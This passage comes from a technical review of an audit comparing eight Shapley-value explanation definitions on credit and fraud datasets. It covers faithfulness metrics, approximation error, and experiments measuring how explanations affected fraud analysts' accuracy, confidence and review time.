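$$\frac{\lVert\phi(x)-\phi(x')\rVert_2}{|f(x)-f(x')|+\delta}$$

The small constant δ prevents division by zero. For sensitivity, x′ is a slightly altered record, and a low ratio means a stable explanation. For contrastivity, x′ lies on the other side of the cutoff, and a high ratio is better because the explanation should change when the decision does.

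Sparsity is the sum of the absolute attributions divided by the square root of the sum of their squares. It is 1 if a single feature gets all the attribution and rises as the shares become more equal. For the refused applicant, it is 1.33 under the marginal definition and 1 when the comparison is with accepted applicants just below the cutoff, where the missed payment gets all 30 points.

### Results on the five datasets

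The sparsity, sensitivity and contrastivity columns give each definition's average rank among the eight, where 1 is best. The last column gives the share of records for which the amortised neural network and a slower KernelSHAP calculation gave the same top feature under the same definition.

| Definition | Sparsity | Sensitivity | Contrastivity | Deletion AUC | Insertion AUC | Top feature matched |
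|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-baseline, zeros | 4.0 | 4.1 | 4.4 | 0.11 | 0.88 | 90% |
| Fixed-baseline, mean | 4.4 | 5.2 | 4.7 | 0.19 | 0.83 | 83% |
| Uniform | 5.3 | 2.8 | 6.1 | 0.15 | 0.76 | 86% |
| Marginal | 4.4 | 3.7 | 4.1 | 0.16 | 0.75 | 80% |
| Joint-marginal | 5.0 | 3.5 | 5.4 | 0.16 | 0.75 | 82% |
| Conditional | 5.7 | 4.7 | 3.9 | 0.16 | 0.77 | 63% |
| Counterfactual | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.9 | 0.20 | 0.77 | 53% |
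| Filtered | 2.2 | 6.8 | 1.5 | 0.18 | 0.95 | 90% |

Filtered values are the sparsest and most contrastive and have the highest insertion AUC, but they are also the least stable. The instability and the contrastivity probably have the same cause, which is the abrupt switch of references at the cutoff. If the filter always selects records with the opposite decision, the refused applicant gets 10.4 points for utilisation and 24.4 for the missed payment. An accepted applicant with high utilisation but no missed payment is compared only with refused applicants and gets 2.6 and −28.6. The contrastivity ratio between these two applicants is 1.79, compared with 0.86 under the marginal definition. The switch therefore improves the contrastivity score of filtered values, although it is a drawback for analysts.

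The differences in deletion AUC, which span 0.11 to 0.20, are too small to rank the definitions, given reported standard deviations of 0.08 to 0.24. The paper's summary also makes some claims that its figures don't support. For instance, it describes the mean baseline as poor on selectivity, although that baseline has the third-best average sparsity rank. Counterfactual values, whose purpose is contrast, rank second to last on contrastivity.

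Marginal and joint-marginal values agree closely, partly because of the models chosen. The two definitions give the same values for a logistic regression in log-odds. The LightGBM trees for the home-equity and card data were at most three splits deep, so each tree could combine only a few features. The definitions could differ more with deeper trees.

No definition leads on both deletion and insertion. Such conflicts are to be expected, because common tests of faithfulness (how accurately an explanation reflects the model) can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, as Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. Two of these tests are sufficiency, which resembles insertion and measures how much of the score remains after keeping only the features that the explanation lists, and comprehensiveness,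 which resembles deletion and measures how far the score falls after deleting them.

Suppose a lender's risk score starts at 5%. It rises by 30 points if the applicant has a missed payment, a debt in collection or both, and by 10 points for high utilisation. An applicant with all three features has a score of 45%. The score is 35% if only the missed payment is kept and 15% if only high utilisation is kept, so an explanation that lists the missed payment does better on sufficiency. Deleting the missed payment doesn't change the score, because the debt in collection still adds the 30 points. Deleting high utilisation lowers it by 10 points, so an explanation that lists utilisation does better on comprehensiveness.

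Shanklin and colleagues conclude that anyone who picks a test must justify three choices: which comparisons count, what result counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. They apply this to a US bank's proposed procedure for adverse action notices. The procedure ranks possible lists of reasons by their average fixed-baseline Shapley contribution. The disclosure rules support some of its choices and leave others open.

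### Approximation error in the fast explainers

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues say their networks were accurate enough for the differences between definitions to reflect the definitions themselves. That is reasonable for zero-baseline and filtered values, where the networks found the right top feature 90% of the time, but much less convincing for conditional values (63%) and counterfactual values (53%).

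The reviewers saw the four features with the largest attributions. For counterfactual values, the networks recovered 63% of the true top three and 70% of the true top five, so on average probably more than one of the four displayed features was wrong, compared with about one for conditional values. These two definitions are harder to learn because the background changes with every record, and the credit and maternal networks had only about 800 training records each.

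The KernelSHAP reference for conditional values is also an approximation. It roughly estimates the true conditional average from 100 background records, giving more weight to those near the explained one. A payment firm with the same time limits would face similar errors, so the audit is still a fair guide to what such a firm could deploy. It is a weaker guide to the definitions themselves, or to what a lender with a month to reply could achieve.

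The audit used only one trained model of each type per dataset, a limitation that matters most for the small datasets. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, retraining the model on German Credit with a different random seed generally changed the explanations more than rerunning the explainer did, while on the larger datasets the explainer's randomness had more effect.

### Other comparisons on credit data

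Sudjianto and Burakov computed two kinds of Shapley values for the same refused applicants in FICO's home-equity data. The first is the evidence of default averaged over feature orders, which equals a conditional Shapley value if the model's probabilities are right. The second uses their filtered background of near-passing applicants. The table gives the average values in log-odds.

| Block of fields | Conditional | Filtered |
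|---|---|---|
| Revolving credit | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Delinquency | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| File age | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Inquiries | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| Trade volume and mix | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Instalment debt | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The totals differ because one explanation starts from the average default rate and the other from people who barely passed. Even so, the two definitions give similar results for the portfolio, apart from a near tie for first place. The gaps are larger in the simulated data, where the blocks share hidden causes. There, delinquency averages 0.62 under the conditional definition and 0.85 under the filtered one, while instalment debt averages 0.12 and 0.03, respectively.

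Attributions can be similar on average and still lead to different letters. In the same simulation, switching to proximity references changed many of the leading reasons but altered the average attributions only a little.

*Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) compares algorithms on German Credit. KernelSHAP, TreeSHAP and a sampling version of SHAP all selected the same ten leading features, but KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP gave only seven of them the same rank. LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the scores of slightly altered copies of the record, selected six of those ten. The study also reports that a single feature is enough to reach 90% of the model's accuracy under every method. This is a weak test on these data because 70% of the loans are good. Calling every loan good therefore gives 70% accuracy, which is at least 90% of the accuracy of any model that is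 right up to 77% of the time.

### Earlier experiments with fraud analysts

Before the 2026 audit, two experiments had tested explanations on professional fraud analysts, but they compared explanation methods rather than definitions of the Shapley value. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) asked three analysts to accept or decline payments at an online retailer. The analysts first saw only the transaction data, then also the model's score, and finally also an explanation listing six features. The explanations came from TreeSHAP, LIME, or TreeInterpreter, which credits features in the same way as the "approximate" option in SHAP's tree explainer. The team ran TreeSHAP with its default settings and mentions background data only for LIME, so the TreeSHAP values were probably path-dependent.

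Half of the payments were fraudulent, so guessing would have been right half the time. The analysts were right 62% of the time with the data alone and 51% with the score added. When they also saw explanations, their accuracy was between 57% and 60%, but none of these results differed significantly from the result with the score and no explanation. All the payments had scores in the range where the model was unsure, which may be why the score misled people.

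In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022), Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same three analysts and made it more like their real work. Fraud made up 15% of the payments, its actual rate in the review band, and the analysts could pass a case to a senior colleague. Each condition had 500 payments instead of 200 or 300. In two placebo conditions, the explanations listed random features or irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the time of purchase.

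They also replaced accuracy with a measure of lost revenue. After analysing the retailer's data and consulting the analysts, they set the cost of a missed fraud at three times the value of the purchase and the cost of blocking an honest customer at 0.8 times. The 0.8 combines a 50% chance of losing the sale with a 10% chance of losing future business worth three times the purchase. The measure divides the total loss by the revenue that perfect decisions would have brought in, including the future business.

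| Information shown | 2021: accuracy | 2021: seconds | 2022: accuracy | 2022: revenue lost | 2022: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 59.5 | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79.2 |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 44.6 | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51.3 |
| With TreeSHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67.3 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 | 80.9% | 10.0% | 65.6 |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 | 83.2% | 11.6% | 57.7 |
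| With random features | – | – | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56.3 |
| With irrelevant features | – | – | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62.2 |

Accuracy is a poor measure of the analysts' performance in the 2022 experiment. Approving everything would have been right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were in any condition. It would also have lost about 13% of revenue if frauds and honest purchases had the same average value.

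The score made the analysts faster, and they passed fewer cases to a senior colleague. No explanation detectably reduced lost revenue, and reviews with TreeSHAP took 16 seconds longer than reviews with the score alone. About 6 of those seconds come from the ten minutes that the researchers added for every case passed on. The placebo explanations did about as well as the real ones.

The analysts nevertheless felt surer with the real explanations. They were certain of 24% of their decisions with the score alone, 27% with TreeSHAP, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME, although the rise for TreeSHAP was not significant. The placebos did not raise their confidence, and they rated the quality of the information lower with placebos than with the score alone. The analysts could therefore tell real explanations from placebos, but this did not improve their decisions.

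Practice may have made the placebos look better, because the analysts saw TreeSHAP as the first explanation and the placebos last. Each condition had only about 75 frauds, of which the analysts caught 49% with the score alone and 38% with TreeSHAP. That difference of about eight payments was too small to distinguish from chance. In interviews, one analyst reported ignoring explanations that made no sense, while another reported double-checking them, which takes time. The analysts also wanted to know how accurate the explanations had been for past transactions.

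### How people judged the eight definitions

The 2026 audit kept the interface fixed and changed only the definition, though some cases came without an explanation. After deciding each case, participants rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong and the explanation as clear or confusing.

The results are odds ratios from a statistical model that allows for differences between people and cases. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference. The clarity figures compare each definition with the average explanation, while the confidence, accuracy and time figures compare it with no explanation. The accuracy column includes 95% intervals calculated from the reported standard errors.

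| Definition | Clarity | Confidence | Accuracy | Typical review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-baseline, zeros | 0.57 | 1.20 | 1.04 (0.71–1.52) | +16% |
| Fixed-baseline, mean | 1.17 | 1.49 | 1.05 (0.71–1.55) | +3% |
| Uniform | 0.79 | 1.02 | 0.84 (0.58–1.22) | +11% |
| Marginal | 1.18 | 1.11 | 0.76 (0.53–1.09) | +1% |
| Joint-marginal | 1.52 | 1.20 | 1.19 (0.81–1.74) | +6% |
| Conditional | 1.23 | 1.58 | 0.99 (0.68–1.44) | +5% |
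| Counterfactual | 1.25 | 1.55 | 1.02 (0.69–1.50) | 0% |
| Filtered | 0.68 | 1.30 | 0.79 (0.54–1.15) | +4% |

If people call the average explanation clear 70% of the time, these ratios imply about 78% for joint-marginal values, 61% for filtered values and 57% for the zero baseline. If they feel strongly confident in 30% of cases without an explanation, conditional values raise that to about 40%. The largest effects on clarity and confidence are at least three standard errors from a ratio of 1 on a log scale, so they are unlikely to be due to chance, even with dozens of comparisons.

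The lead of joint-marginal values is less certain. Marginal values produce nearly the same explanations, so it would be odd if people found them much less clear. Chance could easily produce the difference between 1.52 and 1.18, which is about one and a half standard errors, assuming the two estimates are independent.

The zero baseline and filtered values may confuse people because the case is compared on screen with the whole population, through the score's percentile and the descriptions of feature values as high or low. Mean, marginal, joint-marginal and conditional values make a similar comparison by starting from an average record or score, and people rated all four as clearer than average. Counterfactual values are an exception, since they start elsewhere and people still found them fairly clear.

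No definition reliably improved accuracy, but the intervals are wide. For a case that a reviewer would decide correctly 80% of the time without an explanation, the interval for accuracy runs from 77% to 87% with joint-marginal values and from 68% to 81% with marginal values. With standard errors of this size, the study had an 80% chance of detecting an improvement only if it raised accuracy from 80% to about 87%, and a fraud team would welcome a much smaller gain. The evidence rules out large benefits for most definitions, but it does not show that explanations are useless or harmless.

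The audit also estimates that typical reviews took 16% longer with the zero baseline and 11% longer with uniform values than with no explanation. These estimates seem to conflict with its conclusion that the choice of definition has no meaningful effect on review time.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn that explanations may encourage automation bias, in which people trust a machine's output too readily. Higher confidence without better accuracy is only indirect evidence of this. A direct test would compare how often people follow a wrong score with and without an explanation. The concern is still reasonable, because reviewers' odds of a correct decision fell to about a fifth for each unit of error in the model's score.

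Only five of the 37 participants were professional fraud analysts. Most of the others knew about machine learning, and no more than 38% of the reviewers of any dataset claimed knowledge of its field. According to an appendix, professional analysts found filtered explanations confusing. But the statistical model pools all participants and makes one overall adjustment for professionals, so it cannot show whether they respond to the definitions differently from other people.

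The tasks also differed from live fraud work. Participants could not pass a case on, and the audit balanced cases around the decision threshold and counted all errors equally. Amarasinghe and colleagues had criticised the 2021 experiment for its artificially balanced sample and equal error costs. All three experiments involved Feedzai researchers, and the first two used the same three analysts, so independent evidence from other firms would be valuable.

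### Whether the measures predict usefulness

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested whether the five measures, including sparsity and AUC, could stand in for human judgement. They used the measures to predict the clarity and confidence ratings for each case, controlling for case difficulty and reviewer experience. No measure was positively associated with either rating, and they report that sparser explanations went with lower confidence.

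The averages give that last finding mixed support. Conditional values are the least sparse and raised confidence the most, but uniform values are only slightly sparser and did not raise it at all. The sparsity ratio is also computed over all the features, up to 54 in the card data, while the reviewers saw only four, so two explanations with the same four bars could have very different sparsity.

An accurate explanation of a complicated model may be hard to read, so a weak link between faithfulness and clarity is not necessarily a fault in either. The audit sensibly recommends reserving the formulas for checking explanations against the model. It could not determine whether better scores on these measures lead to better decisions, because it detected no differences in decision accuracy that the scores could predict.

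*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) covers explanations that show people an altered record with a different outcome. It also found generally small correlations between automated measures and human ratings. The correlations varied by dataset, and combining several measures did not reliably improve predictions of the ratings.

Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) argue in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* that most explanations increase satisfaction whatever their quality, so higher ratings than with no explanation prove little. In the 2022 experiment, however, random and irrelevant features did not make fraud analysts more confident. The 2026 audit had no placebo explanations, so it cannot separate the effect of a particular definition on confidence from the effect of seeing any plausible bar chart. Uniform and marginal values had almost no effect,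 though, which suggests that a bar chart alone is not enough to raise confidence.

More accurate explanations can help people, but not every improvement in accuracy does. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 200 people learned to predict the output of an artificial classifier from explanations that were 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% correct. People predicted less well at 70% and 55% than at 100%, but the experiment found no conclusive difference between 85% and 100%, and no further decline from 70% to 55%.

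These levels don't correspond directly to the share of top features that the audit's networks recovered, but they suggest that the small errors for zero-baseline and filtered values may have been harmless, while the larger ones for conditional and counterfactual values could have affected what reviewers understood. The 200 participants also had no knowledge of the subject to rely on, whereas a fraud analyst can check a doubtful reason against the transaction.
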